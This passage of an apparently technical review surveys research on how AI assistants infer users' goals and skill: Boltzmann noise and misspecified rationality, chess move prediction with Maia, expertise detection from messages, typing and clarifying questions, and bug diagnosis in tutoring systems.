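Ghosal and colleagues advise developers to guess low when they cannot fit β accurately. In their simulations, overrating the person usually did much more harm than underrating them. They explain this with three propositions, in which β̂ is the value the observer assumes.

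The first proposition is that if the person always chooses the best option, the true goal is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂, meaning that no other goal makes the choice more probable. The proof relies on the fact that multiplying every option's value by β̂ doesn't change which option is best. But this compares options under one goal, whereas the observer has to compare goals. Suppose a user picks x over y, where x is worth 1 under both goal A and goal B, but y is worth 0.9 under A and 0 under B. A flawless user with goal A picks x, yet at β̂ = 1 that choice has a probability of 0.52 under A and 0.73 under B. So the proposition is not true in general, though it does hold when the right option has the same lead under every goal, as in the spreadsheet example.

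The second is that the observer becomes more confident as β̂ rises. Dividing the Boltzmann formula through by its numerator gives

P(goal | choice) ∝ P(goal) / [1 + Σ exp(β̂ × (r(c) − r(choice)))]

where r is an option's value under that goal and the sum runs over the other options, c. At β̂ = 0 the observer learns nothing, and as β̂ approaches infinity only the goals that make the choice optimal survive. The proof covers these two extremes and starts from a uniform prior, in which all goals are equally likely. With an uneven prior, confidence can fall before it rises. In the spreadsheet example, it falls until β̂ reaches 0.69, because the click is evidence against the goal that the assistant expected.

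The third proposition is that if the person chooses badly, the likelihood of their true goal falls exponentially as β̂ rises. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula includes the better option that the person missed, so the likelihood can't exceed exp(−β̂ × gap), where the gap is the difference in value between that option and the one they chose. For a user who wanted the cells cleared, the gap is 2, so the likelihood is at most 0.61 at β̂ = 0.25 and 0.018 at β̂ = 2. This argument holds for any prior, and it is the best reason to worry about overestimates, because a single mistake can almost rule out a beginner's true goal.

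The case for guessing low is weaker than the third proposition implies, because a low β̂ gives more weight to the prior. If deletion and clearing were equally likely at the start, the assistant would guess that the user wanted what they clicked under either value of β̂. But with a prior of four to one in favor of clearing, the low value leads the assistant to infer that a "Delete row" click was probably a mistake. That inference is wrong for 93% of skilled users' "Delete row" clicks.

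In the table above, overrating beginners causes 178 more wrong guesses than the correct β would, and underrating experts causes 182 more. However, the assistant gives its wrong guess a probability of 93% when it misreads a beginner's "Delete row" click, and only 71% when it misreads an expert's. A low β̂ is therefore safer if the assistant asks when it is unsure. If it always acts on its best guess, a low β̂ leads to about as many extra mistakes, but with experts instead of beginners.

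Ghosal and colleagues' results include two cases where underestimating people's reliability did harm. One appeared when they scored the inferred colour values directly instead of the routes those values led to. In the other, people were far more reliable at comparisons (β = 10) than at demonstrations (β = 0.1), and software that assumed β = 1 for both chose less useful questions.

Still, assistants in use may overrate people more often than they underrate them. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) classed 63.9% of the users in 25,033 conversations as novices and only 6.8% as proficient or expert. In most cases, however, the assistant seemed to perceive the user's expertise as intermediate or higher. This evidence is only suggestive, because expertise in a conversation's subject is not the same as skill with a tool.

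### More data corrects for slips but not for false beliefs

A wrong β matters less as the observer sees more behaviour. If a beginner's slips are independent, the right command will eventually outnumber the wrong one, and an observer with any positive β̂ will settle on the right goal.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds, more generally, that the Boltzmann model can tolerate any error in β. The formula contains only the product of β and the values, so an observer who assumes twice the true β will infer half the true values and still rank the outcomes correctly. The spreadsheet assistant can't compensate like this, because the example fixes the values at 2 and 0 and the assistant has seen only one click. Ghosal and colleagues' software couldn't either, because the researchers had fixed the overall size of the colour values.

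*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this tolerance has limits. A model that assumes perfect choices can't tolerate any error in its description of people. The Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error, but none of the standard models can tolerate a wrong assumption about what people's actions do or how much they care about later rewards. The 2024 paper shows that this is true even when the errors in those assumptions are arbitrarily small.

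The second of those assumptions matters a great deal for beginners. Each time a user clicks "Delete row" believing it empties the cells, an observer unaware of the misconception becomes more certain that the user wants to remove the row. With enough data, a model fitted to experts would still infer the right goal if novices were only more erratic than experts, but it won't if they hold different beliefs about what the commands do.

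### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared the harm done by people's flaws with the harm done by misunderstanding them. They simulated eight kinds of imperfect planner by changing parts of the equation that a perfect planner uses to value its options. For example, one kind looked only a few steps ahead, and another overestimated its control over chance events. An observer then inferred what each planner valued, using either the correct model of its flaw or a Boltzmann model at β = 10.

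Assuming the wrong kind of flaw hurt inference much more than the flaws themselves did. In some cases, the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

In one of their examples, a grid has one reward near the top and another near the bottom. A myopic person who looks at most four steps ahead can see only the bottom reward and walks towards it. The Boltzmann observer assumes the person considered both, so it concludes the bottom reward must be worth nearly as much as the top one, if not more. Something similar could happen with a beginner who has never noticed the sort command and rearranges a table by hand. An observer who assumes the beginner considered and rejected the command may conclude that the beginner wanted some special order.

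A flaw in someone's planning can make their goals easier to infer if the observer knows about the flaw. In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the observer gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information about the preference. A driver who planned three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and would otherwise merge, so the observer gained 0.70 units. Skilled behaviour can be harder to interpret because skilled people with different goals may all sensibly do the same thing, whereas less capable people may make different mistakes depending on their goals.

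In many cases, an observer with an inexact model of the flaw still beat the Boltzmann observer, whether it knew the kind of flaw but not its degree or mistook one form of myopia for another.

These results all come from simulations, and β = 10 assumes that people very rarely make mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that, with short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 reduced the damage and raising it to 5 increased it. Some of the penalty that Chan and colleagues found is therefore probably due to setting β too high rather than to assuming the wrong kind of flaw. A developer who doesn't know what kinds of mistakes beginners make can at least avoid setting β so high.

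### How far a nearly correct model can mislead

No model of people will be exactly right, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to its probability under the model.

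A worst-case theorem covers any task with a continuous range of actions. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose goal the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

The example works like a slider that runs from 0 to 1. People with a high value of a preference θ like settings near 1, and those with a low value like settings near 0. The model is right about everyone except people with θ below 0.001, who are also enormously attracted to one tiny range of settings. If that range is at 1, the observer sees a setting of 1 and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is close to 0. The range is so narrow that the model is almost exactly right on average. But the proof places that range exactly where the recorded actions fall, which is unlikely to happen by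 accident.

The researchers also found a condition that rules out such cases, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as θ increases, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. If both the person and the model meet this condition, then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where c measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak. The reasoning is easiest to see with unlimited data. The inferred θ is then at the peak of the model's average log-likelihood, which falls by at least c/2 times the squared distance as one moves away. At the true θ, it can't have fallen by more than the KL divergence, because that is how far the model there falls short of a perfect description. So the two values of θ can't be far apart if the divergence is small.

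Ordinary behaviour can break the condition. The researchers give the example of a person in a three-by-three grid for whom going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They also assume that the data identify a single true θ. This excludes cases where several goals fit the behaviour equally well, an ambiguity that underlies some of the more pessimistic results about wrong beliefs.

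The KL divergence also supports the case against overrating people. In the spreadsheet example, it is 0.87 when the assistant assumes β = 2 for a user whose β is 0.25, and 0.39 when it assumes β = 0.25 for a user whose β is 2. These figures don't depend on the prior.

Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted planners and people with false beliefs about what their actions do. The error in the inferred goal grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. They also simulated learners by stopping a Lunar Lander program partway through its training. The observer had to infer where the learner was trying to land, and it assumed the learner acted like the fully trained program. Its error was again gradually larger for less skilled learners.

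Ten real people then played the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate all ten, then formed the observer's model by mixing that program with a near-perfect player in different proportions. The larger the program's share, the smaller the observer's error about the landing place. However, some improvement was inevitable because the same program also stood in for the person the observer was trying to understand.

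### Chess players of known strength

None of these experiments compared more and less skilled people. Chan and colleagues used only simulations, Ghosal and colleagues varied the interface, and Hong and colleagues treated their ten players as one. Chess allows a direct comparison because online players have skill ratings and recorded games.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict people's chess moves on the website Lichess. They trained each network on 12 million games between players in a narrow band of ratings. The bands ranged from 1100 to 1900, and the site's average rating was 1525. Every network predicted best near the rating it was trained on. The 1900 network predicted about 53% of moves by players rated 1900 but only 46% of moves by players rated 1100. The best networks for players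 rated 1100 predicted about 51% of their moves.

They also tested two common ways of making a strong chess program play like a weaker person. The first was to limit how many moves ahead the program Stockfish could search. All 15 versions predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the version that searched deepest was the best even at predicting weak players. This is a reason for caution about models that represent low skill as shallow planning, although a shallow Stockfish still judges positions with expert knowledge that a weak player lacks. The second method was to use early versions of Leela, a program that learns by playing against itself. The weakest version predicted at most 26% of moves, which is a reason to doubt that a half-trained program, such as Hong and colleagues' simulated learner, makes the same mistakes as human beginners.

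*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared these models on three groups of players. The table gives the share of moves each model predicted correctly. The Maia-2 model is a single network that takes the players' ratings as input.

| Players' rating | Stockfish, 15 moves deep | Maia, fitted to 1100 | Maia, fitted to 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9% | 51.5% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
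| 1600 to 2000 | 39.8% | 49.1% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Over 2000 | 44.6% | 45.9% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

At least in chess, it is much worse to model weak players as ideal players than as strong human ones. For the weakest group, using the model fitted to strong players, rated 1900, lowers prediction accuracy by three percentage points, while using a program designed to find the best move lowers it by nearly fifteen. The model fitted to strong players was trained on real games, including those players' mistakes, so it still predicts some errors.

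The gap was larger when the model fitted to weak players was applied to strong ones. For players rated over 2000, it did more than seven points worse than the model fitted to strong players. This is another reason not to assume that a low estimate of skill is safe.

Perplexity, a second measure, favours the expert-fitted model even more. It depends on how much probability a model gave to the move the person played, and lower is better. On a different set of positions, the 1900 model had a lower perplexity than the 1100 model for all three groups, including the weakest (4.44 against 5.05). Perplexity is more relevant to Bayesian inference because Bayes' rule uses the probability of an action, not just whether it was the model's first choice. So the chess results do not support a simple rule that a model fitted to skilled people fails on everyone else.

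Applying this to an assistant calls for caution, for two reasons. First, all the models were worse at predicting bad moves than good ones, and bad moves are the ones an assistant most needs to interpret. Second, chess players nearly always want to win, so these studies test only P(action | goal). They don't show how often an expert-fitted model would mistake one goal for another, as happens with the row in the spreadsheet.

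Giving the model the player's rating seems to work better than fitting separate models. Tang and colleagues checked whether the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily as they raised the rating, as it should if players improve gradually. It did in 27% of positions for Maia-2, but in only about 1% for the separate Maia networks. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which also takes ratings as an input. It predicted 57.1% of moves on a common test set, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. Most recorded games are between middling players, so the researchers resampled them to give every skill level equal weight in training. The improvement was still larger for stronger players.

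A model can predict a beginner's mistakes without explaining why they happen. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at a low rating setting and found the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns this activity into a choice of move, the network's accuracy at settings below 1200 rose from 14% to 83%.

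So the network represents the threat even when it predicts that a novice will overlook it. A real novice may not have noticed the threat. A model like this can estimate the probability of a wrong move, but its internal workings are a poor guide to whether the person had a false belief or planned badly. Jiao and colleagues chose positions where the rating setting changed the move, so the size of the accuracy gain applies only to those positions.

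The later Maia models also require the player's rating as input, and an assistant rarely has a comparable measure of its user's skill. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) tried to sort players into seven skill groups from the first 16 half-moves of a game, and the best accuracy was 31.7%.

### Assistants trained with ideal users

Language-model agents can have the same problem if they train with simulated users who explain themselves perfectly. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained small tool-using agents with "strong" simulated users and then tested them with "weak" ones, who left out part of what the agent needed to know. With a standard training method, success fell by 11.2 percentage points for an agent with 2 billion parameters and by 10.9 points for one with 4 billion.

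Much of that drop occurred because weak users are harder for any agent to serve, whichever users it trained with. The fairer comparison is with agents that trained with weak users from the start. When serving weak users, the smaller of those agents succeeded 72.0% of the time and the larger 74.8%, compared with 63.7% and 74.6% for the agents trained with strong users. The mismatch therefore lowered the smaller agent's success rate by about eight points and barely affected the larger one's.

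The researchers' new training method raised the scores of agents trained only with strong users to 72.9% and 80.8%. Training with weak users did not seem to make agents worse at working with strong ones. With the new method, the smaller agent succeeded with strong users 84.1% of the time after training with weak users and 82.3% after training with strong ones. But all these users were programs with information removed at a set rate. The researchers did not test the agents with people who leave things out because they don't know what matters.

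## Estimating how competent a particular user is

An assistant could avoid many of these mistakes if it knew how skilled each user was, but it usually has to infer both the user's skill and their goal from the same few clicks and messages.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A user's competence can't be inferred from their behaviour without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour, biases included. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, since one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the person wants. More data wouldn't help, because they assume an observer who already knows what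 the person would do in every situation.

That planner looks contrived, and an observer might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that could write the explanation out, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, and the instruction to do so is short. So no explanation can be much simpler than a plain description of the behaviour.
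2. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that description. Perhaps the person wants nothing and acts this way regardless. Perhaps they want to do exactly what they do at each moment, and so never make a mistake. Or perhaps they hate everything they do and always choose the worst option.
3. Every sensible explanation has a mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and the planner works against whatever they want. Writing it takes only two extra minus signs.
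4. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is, and the behaviour alone doesn't supply those numbers.

The Boltzmann formula contains β and the user's values only as a product, so flipping the sign of both leaves its predictions unchanged. A user with β = 2 who values a deleted row at 2 clicks "Delete row" exactly as often as a user with β = −2 who values it at −2. Designers sensibly exclude the second user by requiring β to be positive, but no number of clicks could confirm that assumption.

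Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation. If an assistant made no such assumptions, then whatever it did, some reward that fits the user's behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The proof about rewards and planners is rigorous, but the argument about simplicity is less so. It depends on the programming language, and its fourth step relies on examples of how intricate human biases are, so the researchers present it as a conjecture. In practice, every assistant starts with some assumptions about people, and the question is which ones are enough to distinguish an unusual goal from a lack of skill.

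### One click with the skill unknown

The spreadsheet assistant already assumes a good deal. It considers only two goals, fixes the values of the right and wrong commands at 2 and 0, and takes β to be positive. Suppose it doesn't know whether the user is experienced (β = 2) or a novice (β = 0.25), and thinks the two equally likely. As before, it gives deletion a probability of 0.2 and clearing 0.8. When the user clicks "Delete row", it has four combinations to weigh:

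| User | Wanted | Prior × probability of the click | After the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Row deleted | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.982 = 0.0982 | 0.308 |
| Experienced | Cells cleared | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.018 = 0.0072 | 0.023 |
| Novice | Row deleted | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.622 = 0.0622 | 0.195 |
| Novice | Cells cleared | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.1512 | 0.474 |

The four products add up to 0.3188, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability that the user wanted the row deleted is 0.308 + 0.195 = 0.50. The probability that the user is a novice is 0.195 + 0.474 = 0.67.

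The estimate of the user's skill changed because the click on "Delete row" was unexpected. In this situation, a novice clicks it 43% of the time and an experienced user 21%, so the click roughly doubles the odds that the user is a novice. This is unfair to an experienced user who wants to delete the row, because their unusual goal makes them look less skilled.

More clicks won't necessarily correct the error. Over many different rows, a novice who wants deletion 20% of the time and an experienced user who wants it 42% of the time will both click "Delete row" 43% of the time. If the assistant doesn't know how often this user wants rows deleted, it can't tell from any number of these clicks whether the user is the novice or the experienced one.

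### Tasks with a known goal

The most direct way to estimate a user's competence is to watch them do something whose purpose is already clear, such as a tutorial exercise that asks them to empty a row. A novice gets this wrong with probability 0.378 and an experienced user with probability 0.018. One mistake therefore raises the probability that the user is a novice from 0.5 to 0.378 / (0.378 + 0.018) = 0.95. A correct click is much weaker evidence, lowering the probability from 0.5 to only 0.39, and it takes five in a row to bring it below 0.1.

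Fitting β to a user's behavior on tasks with known goals extends this calculation from two levels of skill to a continuous range. Tutoring systems use assigned problems to estimate which skills a student has mastered.

Knowing the user's goal also rules out some of the absurd explanations. If the user clicks differently when the exercise changes, their goal must be affecting what they do. But the assistant still has to assume that the user is as competent in their own work as in the exercise. That is doubtful if the instructions named the command, or if the user hurried because nothing was at stake.

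### People who want the same thing

If nobody can set exercises, comparing the user with other users may help. When many people want the same thing, differences in their behaviour must come from something other than their goals, and skill is a plausible explanation.

Jacob and colleagues use this idea in their latent inference budgets, which represent competence as the amount of planning a person does. The model gives everyone the same unknown reward. Each person also has a personal distribution over budgets, draws a budget *b* before each action, plans until it runs out, and then chooses. The probability of an action is

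P(action | person *i*) = Σ P(*b* | person *i*) × P(action | reward, *b*)

where the sum runs over all budgets. The observer looks for the reward and the budget distributions that together make the recorded actions most probable.

The method avoids planning separately for every possible budget by using anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. A search 20 steps deep produces the answers for one to 19 steps along the way, so computing the whole sum takes about as long as computing its last term.

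The first test of the model used five simulated agents in a maze with five exits. The agents shared the same preferences among the exits, but each looked a different distance ahead (1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps). In situations it had not seen, the model predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps deep, and 5% for one that didn't search at all. It also inferred almost perfectly how far ahead each agent looked, whereas the Boltzmann model found no significant difference between the agents.

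The comparison favors the new model. The simulated agents planned exactly as it assumed, and all three rival models scored below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four directions. The new model still got more than half the moves wrong, which the researchers attribute to poor estimates of how much the agents valued each exit. So even under ideal conditions, the model was better at inferring the agents' competence than their goals.

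Tests on real people gave less dramatic results. One used 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one for a listener to pick out. A literal speaker just names the colour. A more strategic speaker considers how the listener will interpret the description, and might call a purple "blue" because another of the three is a more obvious purple. The budget here is the number of times the speaker and listener reason about each other.

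The researchers sorted pairs of players into six groups by how often they won. Under the best-fitting budgets, the weakest group consisted entirely of literal speakers, and the stronger groups were mixed. This matters for an assistant that reads requests, because an odd choice of word is a clue to what a speaker means only if the speaker is careful rather than literal. But using the budgets hardly improved the model's guesses about which colour the speaker meant. The model was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a version that fitted Boltzmann noise and 83.3% for one that took every description literally.

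In chess, the model predicted 44.17% of moves when it had a separate budget distribution for each band of ratings. A competing model that instead varied how widely players explore alternatives predicted 43.77%. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, but they also rose with the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. So the inferred budget depends partly on the circumstances, and someone in a hurry will look less skilled than they are.

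Limiting the search of the chess program Stockfish had failed to reproduce weak play. Jacob and colleagues also limit search, but they evaluate positions with a network trained on human games, which may make limited search a more plausible account of weaker players. However, they grouped people by known ratings or win rates before estimating planning budgets. Their results show that planning budgets correlate with skill across groups, but not that the method can judge a new user after a few moves.

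### Finding the experts in a crowd

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate each person's skill without any ratings. They wanted to train software on demonstrations from people of mixed ability, knowing only who gave which demonstration. Their model assumes one good way of doing the task, π, from which people depart at random:

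P(action | person *i*) = ρ × π(action) + (1 − ρ) / (number of possible actions)

Each person's expertise, ρ, runs from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for following the policy π exactly. The program learns π and everyone's ρ together. People whose actions fit π get a higher ρ, and their demonstrations then have more influence on π.

Expertise can also vary with the situation. To model this, the program describes each situation by how much it requires each of several hidden skills, and each person by how much of each skill they have. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results, and converts the total to a ρ between 0 and 1. The same person could then have a high ρ for formulas and a low ρ for formatting.

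A milder form of the identifiability problem arises here. Suppose everyone empties a row 80% of the time and deletes it 20% of the time. They may all be experts, with π recommending exactly that mixture. Or π may always recommend emptying it, and everyone has a ρ of 0.6, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 / 2 = 0.8. Such a coincidence is less likely with more demonstrators. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the program can find the true π if it knows which skills each situation needs and the situations overlap enough in those skills. Lowering everyone's estimated expertise in one situation would then change the estimates in others. In practice, though, the program has to learn which skills each situation needs from the same demonstrations.

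Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most tests. In one simulated test, the program learned from three demonstrators who were each expert at one task and almost always acted at random in the other two. It scored 0.70 across the three tasks, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When all three demonstrators were expert at everything, it scored 0.89 and they scored 0.94, so estimating expertise slightly reduces performance when everyone is good.

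The evidence from people is weaker. Six operators of varying skill guided a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of their demonstrations, the software succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the best method that treated all operators alike. But with all six operators' demonstrations, both methods scored 78.0%. The gains were largest, at about seven to eight points, when the demonstrations came from two operators in the same skill group, which is hard to explain by an ability to tell experts from novices.

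The researchers used chess to test the expertise estimates themselves. They split players into five equal groups by rating and looked only at king-and-pawn endgames. The estimated expertise rose in the right order, from 0.9207 for the weakest group to 0.9328 and 0.9329 for the top two. Because the groups were very large and the gaps between them so small, this is little evidence that the estimates can rank individuals.

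The bigger problem for an assistant is that this method treats agreement as competence. If most newcomers to a spreadsheet believe that "Delete row" empties the cells, the program will treat deletion as the right way to empty cells and rate the few people who know better as less competent. Pooling also requires users to share a goal. Chess players do, and so do people installing a program or filling in the same expenses form, but people editing their own spreadsheets do not.

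### What people write

Conversation offers evidence about a user's skill besides the disputed click. In the spreadsheet example, even weak evidence would matter, because the two goals ended up equally likely. After the click, the probability that the goal was deletion would be 0.33 if earlier messages had put the chance of a novice at 0.9, and 0.81 if they had put it at 0.1.

Vocabulary is the obvious cue. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,198 questions that people typed to an assistant for a customer-data platform. Experts wrote slightly longer sentences than intermediate users and used nearly twice as many of the platform's technical terms. The researchers expected novices to write more simply still.

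Sixteen people then had ten minutes for each of two sets of eight certification questions, and could use the assistant. Three experts never used it, which left five novices, four intermediate users and four experts. Participants were instructed not to copy the exam questions, but novices often did. As a result, the novices' questions to the assistant averaged 20.1 words and 1.97 technical terms, compared with 10.8 words and 1.22 terms for the experts. A language model that rated the writer's expertise from 0 to 2 gave the novices 0.67 and the experts 0.44. An assistant that relied on these cues would have given the novices the terse, technical answers meant for experts.

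Thirteen people are too few to show how common this is, and an exam supplies an unusual amount of ready-made jargon. But people also paste error messages, assignments and emails from their managers into assistants, and those who understand the text least may have the most reason to paste it.

*RecQuest* is a larger study in which people had to use their own words. Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026) asked 515 people to find a product by chatting with a shopping assistant. Each person read a story about someone's needs, which pointed to one bicycle, laptop, camera, pair of running shoes or smartwatch without naming it. They also judged 30 factual statements about that type of product, and the researchers called the top fifth by score experts and the bottom fifth novices.

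Experts wrote longer messages than novices (17.3 words against 14.0) and mentioned more technical features per conversation (9.0 against 6.8), but they also said more about how they would use the product. Technical features made up 62.6% of what experts asked for and 59.8% for novices, so their styles were almost the same. A talkative novice could easily look like an expert on these measures, and Kostric and colleagues acknowledge that verbosity, personality and command of the language may all make expertise harder to detect.

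Language models did poorly at sorting these conversations into novice, intermediate and expert. The most accurate one, a small model trained on 310 of the conversations, classified 52.4% of the rest correctly. Labeling everyone intermediate would probably have been more accurate, since that group was defined to contain about 60% of people. Llama 3.3 scored highest on a measure that weights the three groups equally, with 0.382 out of 1. The researchers didn't test any recent large models, so current assistants may do better, but the small differences between the conversations would limit any model.

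### How people type and how they rate themselves

A record of keystrokes would show whether a question was pasted. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) used typing to estimate expertise, on the theory that people type familiar terms more fluently. Forty students researched topics in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot. For each of 1,270 questions, the students rated their own expertise from 1 to 5. The software logged how long they held each key, the gaps between keys and their use of backspace.

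GPT-4.1 then estimated the rating from the question and the typing data. It was also given ten other questions from the same student, with the student's ratings, as examples. Its average error was 0.40 points, compared with 0.49 without the typing data and 0.79 without the text. As expected, students who rated themselves higher typed technical terms faster and more evenly.

The researchers compare the 0.40 with an error of 1.16 for the best earlier method. That is a weak standard because students rated themselves novices on 651 of the questions, so a program that always answered "novice" would have had an error of about 0.95. The system also did worse when its examples came from other students, as they would when an assistant meets a new user. Slow or uneven typing can also come from tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment. Park and colleagues list these problems, along with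 the risk that typing patterns could identify people.

A deeper problem is that the system learned to predict how people rate themselves. In *RecQuest*, self-ratings correlated only weakly with test scores. Self-described novices found the right product more often than self-described experts (44.4% vs. 36.4%). When people were grouped by test score instead, experts did better than novices (40.4% vs. 35.9%). Kostric and colleagues conclude that a test is more reliable than self-report. That is plausible, but each test group had only about a hundred people, so the 4.5-point gap could easily be chance.

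Self-ratings may still be good enough for deciding how to word an answer. In a follow-up to the typing study, 16 of the students compared answers to their earlier questions. On a five-point scale, they gave 4.01 to answers written for the level they had reported, 3.98 to answers written for the level the system had predicted, and 3.59 to answers that ignored expertise. So letting users choose their level from a menu might please them as much as predicting it from their keystrokes. It may not help an assistant recognise their mistakes, though, since someone with a false belief about a command has no reason to rate themselves low.

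### Asking questions that reveal skill

An assistant can also ask questions to test what the user knows. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, first show that it is hard to judge a user's expertise from a single question. They had GPT-4o judge the user's expertise five times from each question, with "unknown" as an option. With a plain prompt, it chose "unknown" for 28% of the questions in one collection and 83% in another, and its judgements often changed from one run to the next.

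The PASSING system asks the user about a topic before answering their question on it, for example to find out which of the underlying ideas they know. It developed its questioning strategies by practising on simulated users, each of whom lacked some of the knowledge needed to understand the answer. Some of them refused to answer questions that were too demanding. In use, the system asks 1.2 questions on average and then assigns the user to one of five levels.

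With GPT-4o and new simulated users, the method chose the right level 77.1% of the time on one collection and 87.4% on the other. Methods that didn't ask questions scored between 16% and 20%, about the same as random guessing, and had little chance of doing better because the same question could come from a user at any level. Removing either the learned strategies for what to ask or those for how to ask it still left accuracy between 66% and 77% across the two language models tested, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking any relevant question.

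Accuracy with human participants was lower, between 56.0% and 76.7%, and it may be lower still with real users, because the participants were only playing novices or experts. The researchers assigned each participant a level and a list of what someone at that level should know. A participant who sticks to the list shows clearly what they don't know, whereas a real beginner may be confidently wrong or repeat a term they have just read.

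### What a stated occupation suggests

People often volunteer a cue to their competence by mentioning their job. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) examines how this affects three small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers averaged each model's internal activity over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and separately over sentences typical of a beginner. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction that represents expertise. They could then score any message by how far it moved the model's activity in that direction.

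Researchers wrote 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations and added a line about the user. A relevant occupation raised the expertise score more than an irrelevant one in nearly every case. Pushing the model's activity towards expertise made its answers harder to read, and pushing it the other way made them simpler.

Other details that should make no difference also changed the internal score. Users' stated income, high or low, affected both the score and the reading level of the answers. Fuentes and Mueller report that race and gender also affected the score, though on average the differences between groups were not significant, and the effects didn't follow a single stereotype. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Reading levels hardly changed with race or gender, so a developer who checked only the answers would miss any effect on the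 score. Stating a relevant occupation narrowed the differences in two of the models but often widened them in Gemma-2-9B.

The same direction affected decisions in a hiring test with 111 résumés. Pushing Gemma-2-2B towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it away from expertise lowered the rate to 24.8%. Yet in Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score does not measure perceived competence equally well in every setting. All three models are old and small, and each user's details appeared in a fixed sentence at the end of the question, which is rarely how people mention them.

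Even if an assistant responded to a user's occupation without bias, it could misinterpret the user's mistakes, because a user who says they have studied a topic for years is describing their knowledge of the subject, not their skill with a tool.

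## Diagnosing mistakes when the task is known: lessons from tutoring

Tutoring software starts with something that a spreadsheet assistant has to guess, because a teacher has set the task. If the exercise is to compute an average, the student almost certainly wants a program that computes an average. The unknowns are how the student went about it and what they misunderstood:

P(approach, misunderstanding | work, task) ∝ P(work | approach, misunderstanding, task) × P(approach, misunderstanding | task)

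This also uses Bayes' rule, but to infer the student's approach and misunderstanding instead of the goal. An assigned task rules out most of the unusual goals that might otherwise explain an odd step, although some uncertainty remains because students misread instructions and some only want to finish. Tutoring research therefore shows how well software can diagnose mistakes under favourable conditions.

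### Reading a beginner's program

Johnson and Soloway (1983), in *PROUST*, describe a system that looked for errors in programs written by beginners in the language Pascal. One exercise was to read numbers until the user types 99999, then report their average without counting the 99999. A student's program worked like this:

1. Set Sum and Count to 0.
2. Read a number into New.
3. As long as New is not 99999, add New to Sum, add 1 to Count, and run the line "New := New+1".
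4. Divide Sum by Count and print the result.

Someone who types 5 never gets to enter a second number. The program adds up every whole number from 5 to 99,998 and prints an average of 50,001.5. The code has no structural flaw that a compiler could detect.

PROUST reported to the student that they seemed to be using "New := New+1" to read the next input and needed a READ statement like the one earlier in the program. Johnson and Soloway trace the mistake to a false belief. Because adding 1 to Count produces the next whole number, the student may have thought that adding 1 to New would produce the next input.

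A line like this is almost certainly a counter in a correct program, but in a faulty one it could be either a counter or an attempt to read input, and only the rest of the program can show which. Here New is used like an input variable. It gets its first value from a READ statement, the loop stops when it reaches 99999, and each of its values is added to the sum.

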